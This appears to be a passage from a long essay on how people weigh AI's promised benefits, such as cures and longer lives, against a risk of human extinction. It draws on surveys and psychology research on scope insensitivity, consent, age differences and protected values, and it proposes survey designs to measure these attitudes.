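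Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship between benefit and acceptable risk in 2013. Their two correlations were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. This may be partly because the measure sets acceptable risk equal to perceived risk, whatever the benefit, when a respondent calls the present risk acceptable. That happened in 40% of judgments in 1978 and 66% in 2013. Handguns had one of the highest acceptable risks on the list, around 70, and vaccinations had about 11, although vaccinations scored 70 for benefit and handguns 26. Respondents were probably judging whether the present level of safety could reasonably be improved, since hardly anyone can think that the benefits of guns justify six times as much danger as the benefits of vaccines.

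Comparing different activities is a poor way to measure how benefit affects acceptance. Vaccinations and handguns also differ in who controls the danger, how familiar it is and how much dread it causes, and Slovic and colleagues report that such qualities affect acceptance too. To isolate the effect of benefit, a researcher has to change the benefit while keeping the technology and the risk the same.

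### When ten times as much counts for nothing

Economists have run experiments of that kind on environmental harm, with discouraging results. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, so the group told about 200,000 birds offered only 10% more than the group told about 2,000.

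This is called *scope insensitivity*. A common explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil, feel bad, and name a sum that fits the feeling. Critics note that the questionnaire described even the largest number as only about 2% of the bird population, so the three programs may all have seemed small. Each respondent also saw only one number. Someone who saw all three would probably have offered more for the larger ones, if only to look consistent.

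Acceptance of risk does sometimes grow with the benefit. The Crohn's patients described earlier accepted more risk for relief from severe symptoms than from moderate ones. But patients know what their symptoms are like, whereas people may feel as warmly about "an end to cancer" as about "an end to all disease".

A proper scope test for AI would give separate random groups the same chance of extinction, the same recipients and the same alternative if the vote fails. It would vary only the size of one benefit, such as 5, 20 or 100 extra years of healthy life for everyone. Bostrom's simplest calculation, which assumes people have 40 years left and value every year equally, provides a benchmark. The acceptable risk is the extra years divided by the new total, or 5 / 45 = 11%, 20 / 60 = 33% and 100 / 140 = 71%. Few people will give answers that high, but if the typical limit were 1% in all three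 groups, the size of the benefit would make no difference.

A yes/no vote can miss growing acceptance if the stated risk is too high. Almost everyone might refuse a 10% chance of extinction for either 5 or 100 extra years of life, even if the larger benefit raised the highest risk some people would accept from 0.1% to 5%. Follow-up questions to find each person's limit would reveal that change. A yes/no vote works best at a risk that roughly a third to two thirds of people accept. Even then, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 30% to 40%.

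### Benefits and risks of ordinary AI

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* is the most detailed study of how people combine AI's risks and benefits. Its 2024 German survey of 1,100 people mostly covered uses and effects such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and job losses. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100 and looked for a formula to predict a statement's average value from its risk and benefit.

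Leaving out two very small terms, they found:

value = 0.67 × benefit − 0.49 × risk

"AI improves our health" scored 31 for benefit and 5 for risk, so the formula predicts a value of about 18. The actual rating was 24, the highest of all. "AI increases the wealth of many people" scored 4 for benefit and 25 for risk, and its actual rating of about −10 was close to the predicted −9. On average, one more point of benefit offset about 1.4 more points of risk. These are points on a rating scale, not percentage points of danger.

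If the formula described a real trade-off, people would tolerate more risk whenever they saw more benefit. The researchers also tested whether extra benefit counts for more or less when the risk is high, and found no statistically significant interaction. With only 71 statements, though, they could not have ruled out a fairly large one.

The formula accounts for 96% of the differences in value between statements, which is almost suspiciously high. "Useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to many people, and respondents who saw AI as more beneficial also tended to see it as less risky. Someone who simply likes AI will rate its benefit and value high and its risk low, and the formula will fit those answers even if that person never weighed benefit against risk. The survey did not randomly vary the size of a benefit, so it can't show how people would respond to a larger one.

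Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the same German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. This time they averaged each person's ratings across statements. Benefit counted 1.95 times as much as risk for the public and 3.2 times as much for the experts. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's formula, these ratios give a *b* of about 0.5 for the public and 0.3 for the experts.

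The experts differed from the public mainly in giving less weight to risk (0.20, against the public's 0.36). Their weight on benefit was also slightly lower, at 0.62 against 0.70. The sample of experts was small, so their true ratio of benefit weight to risk weight could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. If the difference is real, the people who build AI and the public could agree on all the facts about a gamble and still disagree about whether to take it.

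The ratings of "AI destroys humanity" are a reason not to apply these findings to extinction. The German public gave that outcome an average value of −43, compared with −66 for "AI is misused by criminals". Taken at face value, this means they considered criminal misuse of AI worse than human extinction. However, only about 230 people rated each statement, and few would have seen both. The question asked people to assume that the event had come true, so its low likelihood should not have mattered. They were probably reacting to how real each threat felt, much as the people in the bird study reacted to a mental image.

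### Why a bigger promise might win no extra support

If a good scope test for AI found that acceptance did not increase with the benefit, scope insensitivity would be one explanation. But people might also have sensible reasons, such as doubting the larger promise, placing little value on the extra benefit, or disliking the world it would create.

Disbelief can make a larger promise less attractive than a smaller one. In an invented example, Farah thinks there is an 80% chance that AI could halve cancer deaths but only a 10% chance that it could end all disease. If halving cancer deaths is worth 1 to her and ending all disease is worth 5, the expected values are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so she should accept less risk for the larger promise.

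There is fairly strong evidence that people doubt the promised benefits, especially wealth. The German public thought it more likely than not that AI would improve health within ten years, but unlikely that it would make many people richer. In the amateur American poll, only 25% thought in mid-2025 that superhuman AI would ever be possible, and 35% thought so in a later rerun. AI has improved a great deal since, so some of this doubt has probably faded. Doubts about very long life may last longer. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, supporters of life extension rated its likelihood at about 90, while students and online workers rated it at 40 to 45.

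The supporters also rated life extension as more ethical than the students did (99 versus 40). People who doubt a promise often disapprove of it too, so a low likelihood rating doesn't prove that doubt is why they are reluctant.

Diminishing value is the explanation closest to economic theory, and Jones's model predicts it for wealth but not for extra years of life. Yet some people seem to reach a limit for years too. In the first survey by Donner and colleagues, about 37% of respondents chose 120 or 150 years even though they could have had unlimited youth. To them, 1,000 years would be worth little or no more than 150. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes unpublished research in which 198 Britons chose between imaginary worlds. They preferred 2 million people living 100 years to 64 million living 75, by 69% to 31%. Once lifespans reached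 150, the preference began to shift towards having more people. The participants were choosing how to populate a world, not how long to live themselves, but the result fits the idea that years beyond some point matter less.

Some people may dislike how the promised benefits would change the world. That would explain why a quarter of the American sample opposed abundance produced by robots and a third opposed abundance produced by magic. Work gives many people a purpose, and they may see an easy life for everyone as decline. The same dislike would also fit a Pew finding, reported by Donner and colleagues, that 51% of Americans thought radically slower aging would be bad for society and 41% thought it would be good.

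One extra question would do much to separate these explanations. After the vote, respondents would choose between the smaller and the larger benefit, both guaranteed and risk-free, such as 20 more healthy years for everyone or a world where everyone lives as long as they want. People who have no preference get little from the years beyond those 20. People who prefer the 20 years probably dislike something about a world without natural death. People who prefer unlimited life but accepted no more risk for it may have doubted that it would arrive.

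Randomly varying the wording of the vote could test the same ideas. Half the respondents might read that doctors in another country have used the treatment successfully for decades, which should raise acceptance if disbelief was the obstacle. Separately, half might read that anyone can decline the treatment, keep a paid job and live much as they do now. That should raise acceptance among people who fear having a new way of life forced on them, but not among people who object to others living that way. Respondents should also say how likely they think the benefit is to arrive, because they may not believe a statement that it is guaranteed.

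Some people would still accept no more risk for a larger benefit, even if they believed the promise, wanted the benefit and liked the world it would create, because no benefit, however large, would persuade them to risk extinction.

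## Who gains, who bears the risk and who consents

People who want the promised benefits and expect AI to deliver them may still refuse the gamble if the benefits would go to somebody else. Extinction would kill everyone, but the first cures might reach only the rich, or only the country that built the AI. Bostrom accepts that the leading country might gain more than others and that the people who launch the system might gain unusual profits and glory, but his models include neither possibility.

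### Same odds, different people

A survey can vary who shares a risk while keeping the respondent's odds the same. For example, it could offer a treatment with a 90% chance of a thousand healthy years and a 10% chance of immediate death. In one version, only the respondent takes it. In the others, a single draw decides whether the respondent's whole family, country or species gets the thousand years or dies. The respondent's chance of death is always 10%, so people who care only about their own prospects should give the same answer to all four versions. If acceptance fell sharply between the country and species versions, the likely reasons would be the larger number of deaths and the end of humanity.

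The experiment sketched earlier already varies who benefits, and it could add a version in which the cures reach only the respondent's own family.

Researchers can also vary whether individuals decide for themselves or a majority of voters or a company decides for everyone. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between two proposed AI rules that varied randomly in purpose (safety or innovation) and level (national or international). That experiment involved no extinction risk, but one on superintelligence could present pairs of launch plans in the same way.

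People may well accept less risk when a company makes the choice. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A company's leaders would die with everyone else if the launch went wrong, but they would gain more than most people if it went well, so they might accept more risk than the public would.

### The 97% case

A footnote to Bostrom's simplest calculation, the one with a 97% limit, adds that the percentage could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. One reader of the paper turned this into a test case with two deals:

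- **The gamble:** there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years.
- **The certain deaths:** 97% of people die and the other 3% live another 1,400 years.

Both deals give the average person 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Someone who counts only expected life-years must therefore accept both. The reader thought people would overwhelmingly find the second deal abhorrent, because it would kill 7.76 billion people so that 240 million could live for centuries.

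The reader then argued that the gamble is even worse than the certain deaths, because the 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. So anyone who rejects the certain deaths and cares even slightly about future generations should reject the gamble too. To answer possible objections about fairness, the reader allowed a lottery to choose the survivors and to keep groups of family and friends together.

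Bostrom replied that the calculation was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years to live, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

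Anyone who would accept the gamble but reject the certain deaths must care about something besides expected years. That can't be humanity's survival, which favours the certain deaths. They may dislike the unequal outcome or the idea of somebody choosing who dies, or they may value the small chance that nobody dies. The opposite answer, that the gamble is worse, suggests concern for humanity's survival. Neither answer reveals much about consent, because nobody is asked in either deal. To test whether consent matters, a survey would need a version in which everyone had agreed to the lottery beforehand.

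The case doesn't show that expected years are unimportant, or that every gamble with extinction is wrong. It also relies on a guess about how people would react. A survey could test that guess better at Kruger's 10% than at 97%, where almost everyone may reject both deals. At 10%, the matching deal would kill 800 million people for certain and give utopia to the other 7.2 billion. I expect many people who vote yes on Kruger's question would hesitate over this deal.

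Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) provide some evidence on whether people think of the survivors' descendants at all. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they asked British and American adults to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

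| What respondents read | UK: last 20% is the greater difference | US: last 20% is the greater difference |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A statement that survivors' descendants would live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, most people did not see extinction as far worse than near-extinction, so the reader's point about rebuilding would probably not occur to many respondents. The last row suggests a complication for paired questions, since a long description of utopia may make the benefit more attractive but also make extinction seem worse, because there is more to lose. The effect could be weaker in Kruger's question, where people reach the utopia only by taking the gamble.

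### The old and the young

The case for the gamble is strongest for people who will soon die without it. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If success added only 20 years to each life, someone with two years left would live longer on average by taking the gamble at any extinction risk below 91%, while for someone with 60 years left the risk would have to be below 25%.

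Delaying AI could also help younger people but hurt older ones. In a hypothetical example, a ten-year delay cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%. A 20-year-old has a 99% chance of living through the delay, so their overall chance of reaching the benefits rises from 80% to 94%. An 85-year-old has only a 30% chance of living that long, so theirs falls from 80% to less than 29%.

Many people think policy should give extra weight to whoever is worst off, and Bostrom argues that this favours developing AI faster. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in remaining life expectancy is smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but it still exists. Bostrom's argument assumes that poor people would get the treatments AI makes possible. If rich countries kept these treatments to themselves for fifty years,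 many of the poorest people alive today would bear the full risk of extinction and die before they benefited.

Young people have more ordinary years to lose and can wait longer for the benefits. Their case for delay is stronger if, contrary to Bostrom's view, a life is full after about seventy good years, because the old have then had their share and an early launch threatens that of the young. Bostrom also doubts that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to more life. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment that would take either of them to 50, their claims to it seem equal. That is convincing for those two patients, but they would otherwise die at the same age, so the example is little help in comparing a child who might die at 10 with a grandparent who has reached 85.

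Having children could make people more or less willing to accept extinction risk. The mother of a healthy child may refuse a risk that she would take for herself, while the mother of a child with a fatal disease may accept almost any risk for a cure. A survey should therefore ask about children's health, not just whether respondents have children.

Future generations cannot answer a survey, and people disagree about whether they count at all. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic argued that governments plan for them, pointing to climate policy and to nuclear waste rules that cover the coming centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on the current population and often leave later generations in debt. Both points seem right to me, because voters can care much less about future people than about themselves and still not want humanity to end.

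A survey could measure how much people value having children or humanity continuing by changing what happens when the gamble fails. In half of the questionnaires everyone would die, and in the other half everyone would live out a normal life but nobody could have children again. People who refused even the second gamble would be putting a high value on at least one of these. Schubert and colleagues made a similar change by describing catastrophes that sterilized people instead of killing them. The share who saw a greater difference between a catastrophe affecting 80% of people and one affecting everyone than between no catastrophe and one affecting 80% rose from 23% to 47% in Britain. In the United States it rose from 19% to 29%, which could be due to chance.

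### What surveys show about age

American polls fit the idea that older people have more to gain from AI, although none included a trade-off between AI's benefits and extinction risk. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. In the younger group, 11% expected it to be positive, compared with 21% in the older group. In an earlier round, 43% of the younger group and 63% of the older group expected AI to help medical research.

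Personal interest in medical advances is only one possible reason for older people's views. Most people over 65 have retired, and 8% of that age group worried about losing work to AI, compared with 29% of people under 30. People aged 30 to 49 were also as likely as the oldest group to expect a positive impact, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on remaining years of life.

Younger people also worry more about extinction itself. In 2023, YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* describes a 2026 poll in which people aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to emphasize AI's risks over its potential to improve life. The poll listed the risks as job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse.

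No published poll seems to break down answers about AI extinction risk by illness, parenthood or income, so the claim that sick or poor people would accept more risk remains untested. Even good data on these groups would need careful interpretation because, as Bostrom points out, what people say they want can differ from what would benefit them. They may disagree about the danger, care about others or give the answer that sounds respectable.

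The AI polls also don't ask the same people to choose a risk for themselves and then for others. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over that gives a reason to expect different answers. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf consistently overestimated how willing the patients were to give up some of their remaining life for better health. Younger voters who support a gamble for the sake of the old might misjudge older people in the same way.

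### Asking first

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks consent should come before any calculation of benefits. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. The driver asked them first, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

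The comparison makes the gamble look sillier than it is, because a cure for all disease is worth far more than five minutes. Häggström acknowledges the difference, but notes that the possible loss is far greater too and that nobody knows the odds.

The paper also discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. His own figure is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would probably be extinct. A ballot would have to make clear whether the stated risk covers one system or the whole technology.

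In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a "solid majority" of the world's population. A commenter under that reply was less sure that people would refuse. They would accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 99% chance that everyone, now and in later generations, could live a good life of a thousand years. They would think seriously about a 20% risk, but found 95% extreme.

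Häggström answered that ordinary people would find this kind of calculation crazy, admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and said they should at least be asked for permission. The commenter agreed that asking would be good but wouldn't assume how a referendum would turn out, and wondered whether Donald Trump's two election victories had also clashed with Häggström's experience of ordinary people. They added that leaders have made most decisions in history without asking anyone. Häggström's own paper includes an example. In 1945, Manhattan Project physicists thought it very unlikely that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere but could not completely rule it out, and the test went ahead.

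The available polling favours Häggström, but less strongly than it first appears. In *My hobby running deranged surveys*, the amateur poll described earlier, only 6% of Americans called building superintelligent AI a good idea. The question didn't include the promise of thousand-year lives, so the result doesn't show how people would vote on the commenter's terms.

Häggström and the commenter also disagreed about the real risk. Häggström thought that even 20% was wishful thinking under present conditions. When the commenter asked for a calculation to support such a high figure, Häggström declined, saying it would only give false precision to a very uncertain judgment. If a ballot lists the risk as 1% and the true risk is 30%, even a unanimous yes vote is not consent to the gamble people would actually face.

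### Can a majority accept the risk for everyone?

If all eight billion people voted on Kruger's question and 60% said yes, the other 3.2 billion would face a one-in-ten chance of death despite voting against that risk. Under Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks, the yes voters would have chosen this risk and imposed it on the rest.

One argument for letting the majority decide is that a refusal also imposes consequences on people who disagree with it. If the 40% could block the launch, some of the 60% would die of diseases that AI might have cured. If every person had a veto, those who prefer the present would get their way, however few they were. Häggström notes that such a veto would also have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer.

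Another argument is that people can consent to a procedure without liking its result. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) gives the example of voters who lose an election but had already agreed to settle such questions by majority vote. Their earlier agreement makes the result legitimate.

However, nobody has agreed to let a world majority decide whether they live. Democracies normally limit what majorities may do to minorities, and the losers can campaign to reverse the decision at the next election, which extinction would make impossible. Children, who have the most years to lose, would not normally have a vote either. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that anything short of an individual veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore treats a democratic mandate as a separate requirement, I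 think rightly. Majority support would strengthen a company's case, but it would not mean that the people who refused had consented.

The majority's case is strongest if the choice really is now or never. If waiting ten years would remove most of the danger, the majority would be exposing the minority to extra risk mainly to get the benefits sooner. Getting them sooner could still save many old and sick people, but the extra risk would be much harder to justify to everyone else.

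A majority in a survey carries less authority than one in a referendum. Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and respondents usually answer without a campaign, a debate or any expectation that their answers will count. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that voters decide how to express their preferences, while an AI system that replaced voting would infer those preferences in ways people could not follow. The same worry applies, more mildly, to a limit that a statistician calculates from a choice experiment.

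Häggström would also want an election campaign centred on AI risk and voters who understood that risk. In Jain's June 2026 poll, a quarter of American voters thought AI-caused extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. The warnings that September may have changed this, but a few weeks of alarming headlines are not the kind of campaign he wants.

Opinion may also be dividing along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. If a vote on whether to take the risk split the same way, the people forced to take it would mostly be from one political camp, and they might well blame their opponents for it.

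Surveys can test whether people would accept the result of a vote they lost. After respondents answer Kruger's question, researchers could ask whether they would respect the result if most of the world voted the other way, randomly setting that majority at 51%, 67% or 90%. If most of those who answered no would accept the launch after a 67% vote in favor, the argument from prior consent would have some support. If most would not accept it even at 90%, that argument could hardly justify exposing them to the risk.

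## Whether people treat extinction risk as tradeable at all

Some of the people who would reject the launch even after a 90% vote in favor may think that nobody has the right to trade humanity's survival for anything. To find out how common that view is, researchers have to separate it from other reasons for giving the same answer. No study appears to have done this for AI. The nearest evidence comes from research on endangered species, organ transplants and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and from two studies of how people judge human extinction.

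### What "no risk" can mean

People who say they would accept no chance of extinction in return for utopia could mean at least five things:

| Reason for refusing | What the person thinks | Follow-up question | Telling answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected value | Nobody may trade humanity's survival for other goods | Could any benefit be great enough to justify a one-in-a-billion risk? | No |
| Very low limit | A tiny risk would be worth taking | Would you accept one in a million? One in a billion? | Yes, at some level |
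| Disbelief in the benefit | The utopia would probably never arrive | If it were certain to arrive unless everyone died, what risk would you accept? | More than zero |
| Distrust of the people asking | The experts or pollsters have an agenda | What risk would you accept if scientists you trust had worked out the odds? | More than zero |
| Wish for a safer route | The same benefits may come later with less danger | What risk would you accept if this were humanity's only chance? | More than zero |

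Each of the last three questions removes one doubt and leaves the rest of the gamble unchanged. Someone who goes from accepting no extinction risk to accepting 2% once the utopia is certain to arrive had been refusing because they doubted it would. Doubts can also combine, so a final question should remove all three at once. People who still refuse, even when the risk is one in a billion, are the most likely to hold a protected value.

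Disbelief and distrust lead to protest responses. The wish for a safer route is a real preference, but for an option that is not on the ballot.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, used answer options of this kind. They asked 49 people to imagine being regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, and let them tick several answers. In 65% of cases participants called the wheat acceptable if harm was unlikely enough, in 19% they would accept it only if there was no harm, and in 4% they would reject it even then. They also ticked two reasons missing from the table above. In 16% of cases they said that nobody could ever be certain of no harm, and in 25% they feared that one approval would lead to worse ones later. Both worries could easily arise about AI, so a survey should list them.

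### Rules about acts

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that protected values express absolute rules about what people may do, rather than judgments about consequences. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, describe the usual test for them. Participants read about something harmful, such as cutting down old forest, and say whether they do not oppose it, would accept it if the benefits were great enough, or find it unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". Researchers count the third answer as a protected value.

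If the rule forbids an act, the amount of harm the act causes may matter little. Someone may think, for example, that clearing one acre of ancient forest is as wrong as clearing five. People also apply such rules more strictly to what they do than to what they allow. In an example from Iliev and colleagues, opening a dam would wipe out two species of fish but save twenty others, and a fair number of people with protected values would leave it closed.

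Launching superintelligence is an act, while letting people die of diseases it might have cured is an omission. Someone with a rule against acts that risk human extinction might therefore refuse to launch it even if doing so would lower the total chance of extinction, for instance by preventing a nuclear war. A survey could test this by reversing the ballot, so that the launch goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it. A sharp fall in refusals would suggest that people had been following a rule about acts, although some would just be going along with the default.

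### A life for money and a life for a life

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studied how people react when somebody else considers a forbidden trade. It defines a *taboo trade-off* as trading something sacred for an ordinary good such as money, and a *tragic trade-off* as trading one sacred thing for another.

In their second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, who runs health care at a large hospital. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two equally sick boys. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants rated their outrage from 1 to 7.

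Outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert chose the money over Johnny and 2.45 when he chose Johnny over the money. Even when he saved Johnny, participants were more outraged if he thought about it for a long time (3.43) than if he decided quickly (1.51). When he had to choose which of two boys would get the only liver, they were less outraged by a slow decision (3.18) than a quick one (4.37), and which boy he saved made almost no difference.

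These results suggest that some people will resent being asked to trade extinction risk for wealth, not just refuse. A choice experiment could make this worse, because respondents must weigh wealth against extinction in a dozen or more choices, and participants disliked that Robert weighed a life against money at length. Some respondents might quit, and others might reject every offer to show which side they are on. Iliev and colleagues report a similar problem in environmental surveys, where people saw an offer of money for the loss of a natural area as a bribe and said no amount would be enough.

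Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, concluded that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. Iliev and colleagues describe one of his studies, in which opponents of markets for human organs were told that sales would go ahead only to save people who would otherwise die, that poor patients would get help paying for transplants, and that rules would protect poor people from having to sell their organs. Of the opponents who had treated the matter as sacred, 40% changed their minds.

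Opponents received all this information together, so the study can't show how much of the change came from presenting the trade as one of lives against lives. Some of it may have come from protecting the poor, which addresses a practical objection to organ markets. Sixty percent of these opponents didn't change their minds.

### When a reward hardens a refusal

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether rewards make people more willing to compromise in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about, such as giving up land or the refugees' right of return. *Moral absolutists*, who would reject the compromise however much it benefited their people, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students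 and about 80% of the refugees.

Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a peace deal. In one experiment, the basic deal had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. The researchers designed this concession to have no material value for the settlers.

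Adding a reward made people who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Absolutists reacted the same way in one experiment with settlers and one with refugees, where the reward was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the other side's violence, instead of money.

Sacrifices by the other side had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, an Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among the settlers, a Palestinian concession cut the odds of strong support for violence by about three quarters.

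These experiments have a clear advantage over most work on protected values because they used random samples of settlers and Palestinians caught up in the conflict. As *Reframing Sacred Values* points out, researchers in this field have often relied on American college students who volunteered. But Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, not whether anyone would accept a deal. The offers also came from an enemy or a foreign power, and people may not see a cancer cure as a bribe unless they regard the companies offering it as opponents.

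### Wealth and cures

If Baron and Spranca are right, someone with a rule against gambling with humanity will refuse the gamble whether it offers wealth or cures. Ritov and Baron (1999) found a possible exception in *Protected values and omission bias*. Some people were more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to secure a gain. A ballot could present cures as preventing the deaths of people who are already ill, but it would be much harder to present great wealth as preventing a loss.

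Tetlock and colleagues' work predicts a larger gap between the two rewards. Accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for wealth is a very clear taboo trade-off, so the offer should provoke anger. Accepting that risk for cures means risking lives to save lives, so more people should accept the trade, and people should think better of a government that takes a long time to decide.

The experiments by Ginges and colleagues suggest that promising more wealth would win over some people without a protected value but harden the refusal of those who have one. The effect of promising cures is less clear. Saving lives might make the trade seem tragic instead of taboo, but an offer of freedom from violence, which also saves lives, hardened refusals in the experiments. Refusals softened when the other side made a sacrifice. In the case of AI, the founders of the leading companies might make a comparable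 sacrifice by giving up all personal profit from superintelligence, which would cost them a great deal without making the launch any safer.

Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment provides a little direct evidence. Participants expressed a protected value in 30% of cases when the main benefit was more profit for American farmers. They did so in 19% of cases when the benefit was more grain for countries with shortages, and in the same share when it was halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries.

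To test this for AI, researchers could offer randomly assigned groups wealth, cures, or both, as in Kruger's bundle, at the same risk of extinction. If fewer people accepted the combined offer than the cures alone, the wealth would be making the offer less attractive. Absolutists vote no anyway, so counting votes would miss any hardening of their opposition. Respondents should therefore also rate how angry the offer makes them and how strongly they would oppose a launch. The researchers would need to identify the absolutists beforehand, ideally in a separate survey some days earlier, so that the question about principles doesn't influence the vote.

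### How absolute the refusals are

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". In their first experiment, 50 students judged thirteen actions, such as electing a politician who had made racist remarks, and said on average that 57% were never acceptable. An interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that could justify each action they had ruled out. They managed it for about half, but withdrew only about 10% of their original refusals. In a later experiment, people tried to think of exceptions for some items, and the share of those items they treated as protected fell from 48% to 34%. The share for the other items stayed at about 46%.

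The probability of harm made a larger difference. In the wheat experiment, the harms ranged from a rare stomach ache to the extinction of several wild plants and animals. When the benefit was certain, the approval rates were:

- **Harm with a chance of 1 in 10:** 8% in cases where people expressed a protected value, and 34% in other cases.
- **Harm with a chance of 1 in 10,000,000:** 43% in cases where people expressed a protected value, and 86% in other cases.

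Participants rated the probabilities first and stated their principles afterwards. In more than 40% of the cases where they said they would tolerate no harm at all, they had just approved a small risk of it. They may not have meant "no harm" literally. Baron and Leshner also suggest that people may treat very small probabilities as zero. If so, someone who says they refuse any risk of extinction might mean only risks large enough to worry about.

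Refusals about human extinction could well be firmer than refusals about wild plants. The samples were also small, and most participants were students or in their twenties. The researchers challenged only the people who refused. A fair survey would also press those who accept a 10% risk of extinction, for example by asking them to think of a loss that no benefit could justify.

People can also trade deaths against other things when a policy requires it. In *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020) asked Dutch adults to choose between ways of relaxing a lockdown, described by their effects on health, the economy, education and personal income. They used these choices to estimate how much educational harm the average citizen would accept to avoid one death. The study did not involve extinction, but it suggests a useful variation on Kruger's question. That question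 gives no risk of extinction if the vote fails, so respondents can feel that voting no is perfectly safe. A survey could instead put the risk at 3% without superintelligence and 2% with it. Anyone who still voted no would be objecting to something other than the chance of extinction.

### How bad people think extinction is

Schubert and colleagues adapted their question, whether the last 20% of deaths makes a greater difference than the first 80%, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The researchers left the cause of the catastrophe open and lowered the 99% to 80%, which makes recovery easier to imagine. In their terms, people who see the last 20% as the greater difference find extinction *uniquely* bad.

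This question went only to people who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, so the 23% reported for Britain is 19% of everyone there who saw the plain version. The promise of a very long future without war, crime or sadness raised the share from 23% to 77% in Britain and from 37% to 77% among Oxford students. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the share was 86% without that promise and 95% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

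The researchers' main explanation is that people focus on the immediate victims. When the catastrophe struck zebras instead of humans, 44% of British and 35% of American participants found extinction uniquely bad, presumably because they felt less for each animal and thought more about the species. In a later account of the study, Schubert and colleagues conclude that ordinary people's views on this may be rather unstable.

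None of this measures what would persuade people to accept a risk of extinction, because participants compared outcomes and were not offered a gamble. For example, one person could think extinction is far worse than losing 80% of humanity, but still accept a 0.1% chance of extinction to end all disease. Another could see little difference between the two disasters and refuse any chance of either. Only the first person would count as finding extinction uniquely bad, even though the second is the one who refuses to trade.

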